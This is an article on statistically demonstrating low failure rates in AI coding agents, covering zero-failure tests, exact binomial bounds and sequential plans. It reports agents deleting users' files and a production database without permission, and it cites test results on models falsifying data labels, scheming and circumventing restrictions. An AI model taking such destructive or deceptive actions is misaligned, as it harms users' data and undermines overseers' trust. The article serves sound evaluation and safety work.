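# Demonstrating low failure rates in AI systems that are retrained

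## What a claim about rare failures must state

Reliability demonstration is the part of reliability engineering that uses test results to support a claim about how often a system will fail in use. Engineers developed its methods for hardware, and later for software such as telephone switches and industrial safety functions. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now need the same methods for systems built on large language models, whose output can differ between two runs on the same input. One such system is the coding agent, which takes a request in ordinary language, then reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, including some that delete files.

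In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6, running in its coding agent Codex, had unexpectedly deleted users' files. According to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, this usually happened when the agent had full access to the machine, with no sandbox (a barrier that confines a program to one part of the computer). The agent tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal directory, and deleted the personal directory by mistake (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Sottiaux mentioned "a handful of reports", but a failure rate also requires the number of tasks, which could be ten thousand or a hundred million. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use such incident reports only to classify causes and decline to compute rates from them.

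Suppose the developer of a coding agent wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent deletes a user's files without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. Nobody can test the claim as worded. Two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same agent because they assumed different users, settings or definitions of permission. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, held that measurement requires a definition of the significant failures, a description of use, and a target with a level of confidence. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds the unit of use and the exact configuration. Zhao's example, for a customer-support system, is to accept a given version only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure in one conversation about a disputed bill is below 2.5%. The coding agent's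 developer likewise needs to specify the failure, the trial (one unit of use), the operational profile (how the agent is used), the exact version, the target rate and the confidence level.

### Failure and trial

The hardest part of defining this failure is deciding what counts as "permission". Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can choose when it must check with them before acting (Fortune, 2026), and some programmers let it proceed alone to save time. A user who has switched off every confirmation has permitted the agent to run commands without asking, but has hardly agreed to lose a personal directory, so the definition cannot rest on the settings alone. A workable definition would count a trial as a failure if, by its end, the agent has deleted or overwritten any file that existed beforehand, unless the user's request or later answers covered the loss of that file.

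The developer must still say whether a file counts if a backup survives, whether an attempt counts if the sandbox blocked it, and whether the definition covers databases. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misinterpreted a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage at a rental management platform. A definition limited to documents in the user's folders might have excluded this incident.

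The definition of failure can greatly change the measured rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models under three nested definitions: harmful responses only, harmful responses plus any other failure to refuse, and all of these plus gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish at a rate of 6.10%. Gemma produced almost none, but failed to refuse at a rate of 14.14%. The ratio between the two models' failure rates therefore depended on the definition used.

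A trial is one run of the agent on one task. The developer has to define where it starts and stops. For example, a trial might start with the user's request, in a freshly restored copy of the files, and stop when the agent reports that it has finished, the user breaks off, or the agent reaches a step limit. Pan and colleagues mention task-hours and tool calls as other possible units, and Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) suggest the number of calls to an algorithm in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. For generative AI, Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) say in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* that the error rate on the required task is often more meaningful than time to failure.

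A failure rate depends on whether it is measured per task or per command. If a task takes 50 commands and a failed task contains one bad command, then 1 failure in 1,000 tasks is 1 in 50,000 commands, and a developer who quotes the second figure makes the agent sound fifty times safer. Counting by task also means that an agent that deletes a file at step 12 and then completes the job has failed the trial. Zhao argues more generally that assessors of agents must consider intermediate actions and side effects even when the final response looks correct, and treats a full reliability framework for agents as future research.

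### The operational profile and the failure rate

Whether the agent deletes something depends heavily on the scenario, meaning the request, the files or other surroundings, and the tools available. The operational profile describes how often each kind of scenario occurs in actual use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, write it as a probability distribution *Q* over all possible inputs, but concede that a profile giving every input its own probability is far too detailed to obtain in many applications. Assessors therefore group scenarios into kinds. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses systems of several language-model agents, uses groups whose cases should be similar in difficulty, and counts how many cases in a usage log fall into each group.

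Let *θ(s)* be the probability that the agent fails when it meets scenario *s*. The failure rate *p* is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the operational profile:

$$p = \sum_s Q(s)\,\theta(s)$$

Frankl and colleagues give the formula for a conventional program that always treats the same input the same way. For such a program, *θ(s)* is either 0 or 1, and the sum is the total probability of the inputs on which the program fails. With a language model, *θ(s)* can be anywhere from 0 to 1, since the agent may handle a request properly four times and wipe the directory on the fifth.

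Some invented numbers show how the average behaves.

| Kind of scenario | Share of tasks | Probability of failure | Failures per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits inside a project | 98% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 |
| Clean-up of old files | 1.9% | 1 in 500 | 3.8 |
| Scripts that redefine the home directory | 0.1% | 1 in 5 | 20.0 |
| All tasks | 100% | | 24.8 |

The agent fails on about 25 of every 100,000 tasks, well inside the target, but four fifths of those failures come from a kind of script that makes up 0.1% of its tasks. If the same agent is used by system administrators, for whom such scripts are 0.5% of tasks and ordinary edits are correspondingly fewer, the scripts alone cause 100 failures per 100,000 tasks. The total rises to about 105, and the claim is false. Zhao cites a real example in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another,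 so changing the assumed mix of the two substantially altered the model's inferred reliability.

The shares that matter most can also be the hardest to estimate. If a log of 1,000 tasks contains a single home-directory script, the natural estimate of the scripts' share is 0.1%, but that estimate is fragile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each share instead of one number. With a prior weight of 2, a common choice, the scripts' share is between 1/1,002 and 3/1,002, or roughly 0.1% to 0.3%, so they contribute about 20 to 60 failures per 100,000 tasks. A larger problem arises when a test's mix of scenarios differs from real use, and these ranges don't correct for that.

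### Version, target rate and confidence level

A claim covers one version of the system, which the model's name alone does not identify. Zhao includes the weights, system prompts, decoding settings, retrieval, filters, permissions and routing in the configuration. The Codex deletions are a good reason to include permissions. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that no reported deletion occurred behind the sandbox or in the modes that require approval. A developer who tests with the sandbox on, but lets users turn it off, has tested a configuration that some users do not run. A separate claim for each mode would be cleaner.

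Retraining also produces a new version. Here, retraining means any further training that changes the weights, from a small fine-tune to training from scratch. It can raise or lower *θ(s)* in any scenario, including those the new training data does not cover. The claim about the old version therefore does not apply to the new one until someone has justified it for that version.

Even at the target rate of 1 in 1,000, there can be many failures, because the expected number of failures is the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate, and the number of tasks can be very large. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users for Codex. By October, an article in Chinese, 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), reported more than 40 million for Codex and ChatGPT for Work together. If 40 million people each gave an agent one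 task a week, a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would mean 40,000 unauthorised deletions every week.

Musa and Ackerman suggest choosing the target that minimises total cost over the life of the software, since a stricter target makes testing cost more and cleaning up after failures cost less. This is sensible, but the total includes users' losses, such as a deleted directory of family photographs, only if someone decides to count them.

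The confidence level reflects the assessor's uncertainty about *p*, which no finite number of trials can reveal exactly. The assessor computes a 95% upper confidence bound, using a method whose bound falls below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. The developer may make the claim only if this bound, and not just the observed rate, is below 1 in 1,000. In Zhao's customer-support illustration, the estimated failure probability is 1.8%, below the 2.5% criterion, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence neither supports acceptance nor proves that the true rate is too high. The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests, not the probability that this particular agent meets the target. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief about the rate as well as test results.

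A claim about a rare failure involves three kinds of uncertainty. The first two are which scenario the next user will bring and what the model will output in that scenario. Both are part of the failure rate *p* itself and would remain even if the assessor knew *p* exactly. The third is the assessor's uncertainty about *p*, which further trials reduce.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between questions data noise and the variation between repeated answers to one question prediction noise, and shows that the two add up to the total. For a trial scored 1 for failure and 0 for success, with the scenario *S* drawn from the operational profile, the sum is

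$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}[\theta(S)] + \mathrm{E}[\theta(S)(1-\theta(S))]$$

The left side is the variance of one trial's outcome. The right side is the variance between scenarios plus the average variance between runs of the same scenario. For example, one agent might fail with probability 1 in 1,000 in every scenario, while another always fails in one of a thousand equally common scenarios and never in the rest. Both have a failure rate of 0.001, and trials that each use a freshly drawn scenario cannot distinguish them. A thousand runs of one scenario would produce about one failure from the first agent and either none or a thousand from the second, so repeated runs need separate treatment.

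### Finding faults and measuring failure rates

Developers do most of their testing to find and repair failures rather than to estimate how often they occur in use. Frankl and colleagues call this debug testing, in which the tester looks for inputs likely to make the program fail. They distinguish it from operational testing, in which the tester draws inputs from the operational profile and waits for failures. Suppose one group of inputs causes failures, and these inputs have probability *q* in actual use and *d* in the debug tester's selection. A skilled debug tester makes *d* much larger than *q*. The share of failed tests then estimates *d*, which has no necessary relation to *q*. The tester can correct for the difference by reweighting the results, but only if the tester knows how much more often each kind of input appeared in the tests than it does in use. Reweighting can't make up for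 kinds of input that the tests left out.

Counting the faults in a system does not show how often it will fail, as Ed Adams of IBM found in a study of nine large software systems over many years of operation. According to *Software Metrics Programs*, a guide last revised in 1999, about 34% of the known faults in each system led to failures with a mean time to occurrence of more than 5,000 years. Perhaps one user among many thousands ever saw such a failure, and saw it once. Less than 2% of the faults had a mean time to occurrence below five years, and these were the ones users noticed.

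In Zhao's illustration, removing a hundred 5,000-year faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one five-year fault lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A team could therefore report a hundred repairs and leave its users' experience almost unchanged. Evidence as good as Adams's is scarce. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, points out that most fault data don't include any measure of usage, and that Adams had one because IBM charged customers by machine use.

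The same caution applies to published scores for coding agents. The scores for avoiding data-destructive actions in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex system card, as reproduced by OwnYourAI, rise from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The newer model did markedly better on the evaluation's cases, but the score does not account for how often users meet such cases. It therefore cannot establish whether the model destroys data in 12% of real tasks or in fewer than 0.1%. For a different risk, disallowed content, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes a test set of "challenging examples from production data". Those examples come from real use, but because they were selected for difficulty, their mix differs from that of overall traffic.

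Searching for faults is still worthwhile. Frankl and colleagues observe that when failures are extremely rare in use, operational testing will almost never trigger one, so debug testing offers the only hope of removing more of them. But debug testing cannot demonstrate that the resulting failure rate is low. To demonstrate that, the developer needs trials drawn from the operational profile, and Frankl and colleagues judge the necessary number infeasible for the very lowest rates.

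## How many trials a low failure rate needs

Suppose the coding agent's failure rate is *p* and the developer runs *n* trials, drawing a fresh scenario from the operational profile for each. If the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the agent gets through all of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent exactly at the target rate *p₀* therefore has a chance of (1 − *p₀*)ⁿ of a clean record, and a worse agent has a smaller chance. The developer needs this chance to be no more than *α*, the accepted risk of passing an agent that misses the target. For a claim at 95% confidence, *α* is 5%:

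$$(1-p_0)^n \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

For a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer needs 2,995 trials without a failure. That number is ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, rounded up. A zero-failure test has a fixed number of trials, and the system passes only if none of them fails.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, apply the formula to software that estimates customers' ages at shop self-checkouts. They treat its answers as a rule of thumb, because the formula assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure and some faces are harder to judge than others. Scenarios for a coding agent vary in difficulty at least as much. The formula still holds exactly if testers draw a scenario separately and at random from the profile for each trial, because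 every trial then has the same probability of failure, *p*, before its scenario is drawn.

For small target rates, ln(1 − *p₀*) is about −*p₀* and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the required number of trials is about 3/*p₀*. Conversely, *n* trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the same sample sizes for safety tests of language models.

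| Target rate | Clean trials needed, 95% confidence | Rule of three | Clean trials needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30,000 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 300,000 | 460,515 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 1.5 times as many trials, while a target failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

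### Tests that allow some failures

One failure in 2,995 trials ends a zero-failure test, but it doesn't show that the agent misses the target. The observed rate is then about a third of the target. To find out what such a result supports, the assessor looks for the failure rate *p_U* at which *k* or fewer failures in *n* trials would have a probability of exactly *α*:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p_U^{\,j}\,(1-p_U)^{n-j}=\alpha$$

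This *p_U* is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound. With *k* = 0, the sum has one term and the equation reduces to the zero-failure formula. One failure in 2,995 trials gives a bound of about 1 in 630, so the developer cannot make the claim. With one failure, the developer needs 4,742 trials to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to decide whether to accept control software whose vendor doesn't reveal how it works. The bound is the 1 − *α* quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, which ordinary spreadsheets can compute. The guarantee requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, so *CORE-RL* resets its simulator to a fresh random state before every trial. For the coding agent, the equivalent is a newly restored file system and a newly drawn task.

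Common approximations can be inaccurate when failures are rare. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution has zero width when no trial fails, so even 20 clean trials would appear to prove that a system never fails. The Wilson interval is much better, and *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a way of testing AI agents, uses it in practice but proves its guarantee for the exact interval. But a one-sided 95% Wilson bound falls below 1 in 1,000 after only 2,703 clean trials, and an agent that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 times would pass all of them 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow. Modern software computes the exact bound just as easily, so there is little reason to use anything else.

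The number of trials needed also depends on whether the published interval is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is a 97.5% bound. Getting that bound below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,688 trials without a failure. Either convention is sound, but the developer should choose one before testing and report which one it chose.

### What 95% confidence means

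An agent that misses the target has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. *AgentAssay* proves this kind of guarantee for tests of fixed size. The guarantee does not determine what share of the passing agents miss the target, because that also depends on how many of the agents tested miss it.

Suppose 90 of 100 candidate agents fail in exactly 1 task in 1,000 and the other 10 fail in 1 task in 10,000. After 2,995 trials each, about 4.5 of the worse agents and 7.4 of the better ones should have no failures. About 38% of the agents that pass therefore miss the target, even though the test passes only 5% of the worse agents, as designed.

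A pass is also weaker evidence than "95%" suggests when the failure rates being compared are close. An agent at half the target rate produces 2,995 clean trials 22% of the time, against 5% for an agent at the target, so a clean record multiplies the odds in favour of the better agent by about 4.5. Kaur calculates that multiplying these odds by ten takes about 4,600 clean trials, and by a hundred about 9,200. The hundredfold standard would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Kaur's approach requires the assessor to state openly how serious each error would be, which the customary 95% threshold does not.

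The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate. After 2,995 clean trials, the agent's rate might be 1 in 1,500 or 1 in a million, and the test results hardly distinguish between the two.

### The chance that a good agent passes

An agent that fails half as often as the target allows would still probably not pass the test. At a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, the chance of 2,995 clean trials is 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵, or about 22%. At 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, the chance is about 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, the agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000.

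Reliability engineers call the risk of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the risk of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, note that larger tests with more observed failures generally reduce both. The following table applies this to the coding agent, with the consumer's risk held at 5% for a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

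| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 16,959 | 77% | over 99% |
| 17 | about 25,500 | 90% | over 99% |

The zero-failure test needs the fewest trials to support the claim, but it suits only an agent whose failure rate is far below the target. If the developer expects a rate of about 1 in 10,000, allowing one or two failures is worth the extra trials. If the developer expects 1 in 2,000, a fair chance of passing requires more than eight times the minimum number of trials, and improving the agent first may be a better use of the money.

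Ivrissimtzis and colleagues nevertheless prefer to allow no failures. They argue that people who accept a few failures are often compensating for poor test images, and that it is better to clean up the test set than to hide its defects in a tolerance. This argument is reasonable for blurred photographs but weaker for an agent that varies from run to run, since even an excellent agent will sometimes fail a fair task.

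### Adding trials after a failure

Suppose the developer plans 2,995 trials and one of them fails. The table shows that 4,742 trials with one failure would have supported the same claim, so it is tempting to run another 1,747 and report the total. Each of the two tests has a 5% risk of passing an agent exactly at the target, but a developer who is willing to use either runs a higher risk. Such an agent can now pass in two ways:

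- It has no failure in the first 2,995 trials, with a probability of 5.0%.
- It has exactly one failure in the first 2,995 trials and none in the next 1,747, with a probability of 2.6%.

The real risk is therefore 7.6%. It rises to 9.4% if the developer would also go on to 6,294 trials after a second failure, and to 10.8% with a further extension to 7,752. With no limit on extensions, chance is certain to produce a long enough run of successes eventually for an agent exactly at the target to pass, and the developer would still report a 95% bound.

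Restarting the count from zero after each failure is worse. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the target has a 5% chance of passing each new test, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least one. A reader who sees only the last attempt cannot know about the others. Testing several versions in turn creates a similar problem.

Changing the pass mark after a test has much the same effect. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the age threshold afterwards, at the lowest value that catches every under-age customer in the sample, and acknowledge that this can make the reliability estimate optimistic. The coding agent's developer would do the same by tightening a filter on delete commands until it blocked every bad deletion in the test, then counting those trials as free of failures. The filter may be a good idea, but the developer needs fresh trials to show how well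 it works.

The developer can leave the number of trials open, but must fix the stopping rule in advance and choose it so that an agent exactly at the target failure rate has no more than a 5% chance of passing overall. In a simple two-stage plan, the agent passes if it has no failures in 3,400 trials. If it has exactly one, the developer continues to 5,320 trials in total and passes the agent if there are no more failures. An agent exactly at the target has a 3.3% chance of passing at the first stage and a 1.7% chance of passing at the second, for a total of 5%. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 91% of the time, almost as often as in the fixed test of 4,742 trials, and 71% of the time it needs only the first 3,400.

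Other plans let the developer check the results after every trial. One uses a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Before testing, the developer chooses a rate that the agent can plausibly achieve, such as 1 in 10,000. After *n* trials with *k* failures, the developer calculates how much more probable the results are at that rate than at the target:

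$$L=\left(\frac{0.0001}{0.001}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.9999}{0.999}\right)^{n-k}$$

The agent passes as soon as *L* reaches 20. *L* starts at 1, rises slightly with each success and falls to about a tenth of its value with each failure. For an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the target, *L* behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An agent at the target or worse therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, no matter how often the developer checks the results.

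Under this plan, the agent passes after 3,327 trials if none has failed, after 5,885 if one has, and after 8,443 if two have. Being able to check the results at any time requires 332 more clean trials than the fixed test. An agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 always passes eventually, after about 4,470 trials on average. An agent that fails 1 in 2,000 trials may never pass, because it fails once every 2,000 trials on average and each failure adds 2,558 to the number of trials required. A developer who expects that rate should use 1 in 2,000 in the formula instead of 1 in 10,000. The agent can then pass after 5,987 trials if none has failed, and each failure adds only 1,386.

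All of these plans assume that the agent stays the same throughout. If the developer repairs it after a failure, the earlier trials tested a different version.

### Reading published zeros

AI developers often report that a model never misbehaved in a test. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, collect several such results and object that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a study of training against scheming, in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. The exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 in 935, so the result does not quite support a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, though it does at 93%.

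OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains some larger tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. OpenAI also took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had the model produce a new final turn for each, and used a monitor to grade any misconduct from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Severity 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

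| Published result | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Misgrading by o4-mini: 0 in 2,800 | 0 | 1 in 935 |
| False labels, harm explained: 0 in 20,000 | 0 | about 1 in 6,700 |
| False labels, harm not explained: 17 in 10,000 | 1 in 590 | about 1 in 390 |
| Coding tasks, severity 4: 0 in 54,218 | 0 | about 1 in 18,100 |
| Coding tasks, severity 3 or above: 34 in 54,218 | 1 in 1,600 | about 1 in 1,200 |

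The last row is the most relevant to a coding agent that must not delete files. It includes 34 failures, yet its bound is lower than the one from 2,800 runs with no failures. As a simple count, it would support a claim of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but it covers one turn of each conversation, uses simulated tools, and relies on a monitor to recognise misconduct. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about use within the company, because outside customers bring different tasks.

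The two rows on false labels show that a result of zero failures may apply only to the conditions tested. The runs used the same model and the same research task, but failures occurred at a measurable rate under one set of instructions and none were observed under the other. Twenty thousand runs of one task give a tight bound on the failure rate for that task, but no bound for the operational profile.

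Many reports of a zero failure rate omit the number of runs. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a rate of 0.00% on an internal test of whether the model circumvents restrictions, against 0.29% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the test had 500 runs, a model with Sol's failure rate would have had no failures 23% of the time. That chance would fall below 5% only with about 1,030 runs or more. The system card also gives a rate of 0.0% for destructive actions in simulated office work, without the number of runs. At 95% confidence, zero failures in 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to almost 3%, and zero in 3,000 runs with a rate of up to 0.1%.

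Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Developers already have these counts, so they could publish them and the resulting bound with almost no extra work. Widely used public test sets are also small for demonstrating low failure rates. Zero failures on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, supports an upper bound of 1 in 174 on the failure rate. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts would get that result 59% of the time.

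A week after releasing the system card, OpenAI added a statement that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That is correct, but it applies equally to 50 runs and to 50,000, so readers still need to know the number of runs.

### Rates too low to show by testing

Halving the target failure rate roughly doubles the number of trials needed, and some systems would need more than anyone could run. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight-control software with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so seeing a single failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini addressed the same problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*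 (1993). They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the immediate prompt was a set of requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour or per cycle.

Self-driving cars face the same problem at a less extreme failure rate. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation used a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that self-driving cars meet this benchmark would take 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. In the RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

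Butler and Finelli also examine two ways to avoid running that many trials. The first is to extrapolate from a record of repairs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control requirement once 23 bugs were gone, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. The trend might also not continue, and nobody could check whether it had.

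The second is to combine several safeguards and multiply their failure rates. A majority vote among three programs that each fail once in a million runs would fail about three times in a trillion, if the programs' failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program processed a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow. A coding agent with a second model reviewing its commands raises the same difficulty. If the agent attempts a wrongful deletion in 1 task in 1,000 and the reviewer misses 1 dangerous command in 1,000, the product is one in a million. But the scripts that misled the agent may also mislead the reviewer. If the reviewer misses half of the attempted deletions, the combined rate is 1 in 2,000. The developer therefore has to test the combination,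 which takes the original number of trials.

The argument is about cost and time, so it is weaker for systems that are quick to test. Butler and Finelli concede that if a system receives only one input a month in service but testers can run it in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could show that it meets even their strictest requirement. They set such cases aside because a flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second. A coding agent is in between, because its trials are slow but the developer can run thousands at once. If a trial takes ten minutes and costs $1, both invented figures, a developer running 1,000 copies could show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in half an hour for about $3,000. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three weeks and $3 million, and one in a billion would take 57 years and $3 billion.

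Running enough trials to test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore quite feasible. At that level, it is harder to ensure that the scenarios match actual use and that the judge notices every failure. Kaur assumes that a practical safety test can run at most 100,000 trials. Even 100,000 trials without a failure cannot double the odds that a model's failure rate is half of some feared level, rather than at that level, if the feared level is below about 1 in 70,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger tests. That could include methods that estimate rare failures without counting them directly.

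Testers can also make a more modest claim, about how likely a system is to avoid accidents over a limited period of future operation rather than over its lifetime. Strigini suggests this approach in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*. In one of Strigini's examples, a vehicle completes a year without an accident, which gives sufficient confidence for five more vehicle-years. If those also pass without an accident, the six accident-free vehicle-years support another thirty. The fleet can grow quickly while the accepted risk at each step stays constant. The calculation requires some prior confidence that the system is very safe, which has to come from evidence other than the driving record.

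The developer of a coding agent could release it in similar steps, first to a few hundred users and then to more. The largest agents have millions of users a week, so ordinary use would soon provide enough tasks to measure a failure rate of one in a million. But any files the agent deleted would belong to real users, and the developer would still need a way to learn of every deletion.

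## Choosing scenarios when failure depends on them

The sample sizes above are based on a single failure rate, but an agent may fail far more often in some scenarios than in others. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), Google's Gemma answered each of 5,694 prompts 150 times, and 0.63% of its responses were unsafe. Only 290 prompts (5%) produced at least one unsafe response, compared with the roughly 61% that would have done so if every prompt had carried the same risk.

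### Unequal failure probabilities

The binomial calculation still holds when failure rates differ between scenarios, provided the tester draws a fresh scenario from the operational profile for each trial. For example, a coding agent might fail 10% of the time on one kind of task, which makes up 1% of its use, and never fail on anything else. Its overall failure rate would be 10% of 1%, or 1 in 1,000. A test of 2,995 trials would include about 30 of the risky tasks, and the agent would pass without a failure 5% of the time, as the formula predicts.

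Many developers instead use a fixed list of scenarios and run the agent once on each. The trials then have different failure probabilities, *θ₁* to *θₙ*, with an average of *θ̄*. If the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is the product of the success probabilities. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means limits this product, because the geometric mean of a set of non-negative numbers never exceeds their ordinary average:

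$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\theta_i)\;\le\;\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-\theta_i)\right)^{n}=(1-\bar\theta)^n$$

The right-hand side is the chance of a clean record for an agent that fails with probability *θ̄* in every scenario. Unequal probabilities with the same average can only lower that chance, so the zero-failure bound still holds for the average. Suppose a list has 3,000 scenarios and the average failure probability is 1 in 1,000. If all the probabilities are equal, the agent has a 5.0% chance of a clean record. That chance falls to 4.2% if the agent fails 10% of the time in 30 scenarios and never in the rest, and to zero if it always fails in three scenarios and never in the rest.

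Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, prove that the exact upper bound also holds when some trials fail, except in the irrelevant case where all but one fail. The corresponding lower bound is slightly too high when there is exactly one failure, an error that Mattner and Tasto find in several earlier papers. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, give a corrected formula. A developer who only wants to show that failures are rare can ignore this error, because they need only the upper bound.

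The more serious limitation is that *θ̄* is an average over the scenarios on the list. The bound extends to the failure rate in use if the developer drew the list at random from the operational profile, but it covers only the listed scenarios if engineers wrote them. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, similarly argues that a benchmark result may be good evidence about further items generated by the same rules but poor evidence about open-ended professional work. Adding thousands of items generated by those rules would tighten the bound but would not extend it to such work.

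### When the test differs from actual use

Suppose the developer's test omits the risky 1% of tasks. The agent then passes every time, whatever the size of the test. After a million clean trials, the formula would give an upper bound of about 1 in 334,000, while users would still lose files in 1 task in 1,000. Including too few risky tasks also makes the test too easy to pass. If they make up 0.2% of the test instead of 1%, the agent passes a test of 2,995 trials 55% of the time instead of 5%.

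Test conditions can easily differ from real use. A test machine may have no cloud drive attached and an empty home directory, and engineers may phrase requests more neatly than users do. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A tester could therefore include every kind of task in the right proportion and still measure the wrong failure rate.

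One response is to measure how closely the test matches actual use. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes methods for comparing the mix of conditions in a test suite with the mix in the target environment. But a good overall match is weak evidence that a test will catch rare failures. The test that omits the risky tasks matches actual use for 99% of tasks but misses all of the failures.

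A more useful measure is the largest ratio between a scenario's share of use and its share of the test. Let *Q(s)* be the share in use and *T(s)* the share in the test, and suppose that no scenario is more than *r* times as common in use as in the test. Then

$$p_{\text{use}}=\sum_s Q(s)\,\theta(s)\;\le\; r\sum_s T(s)\,\theta(s)=r\,p_{\text{test}}$$

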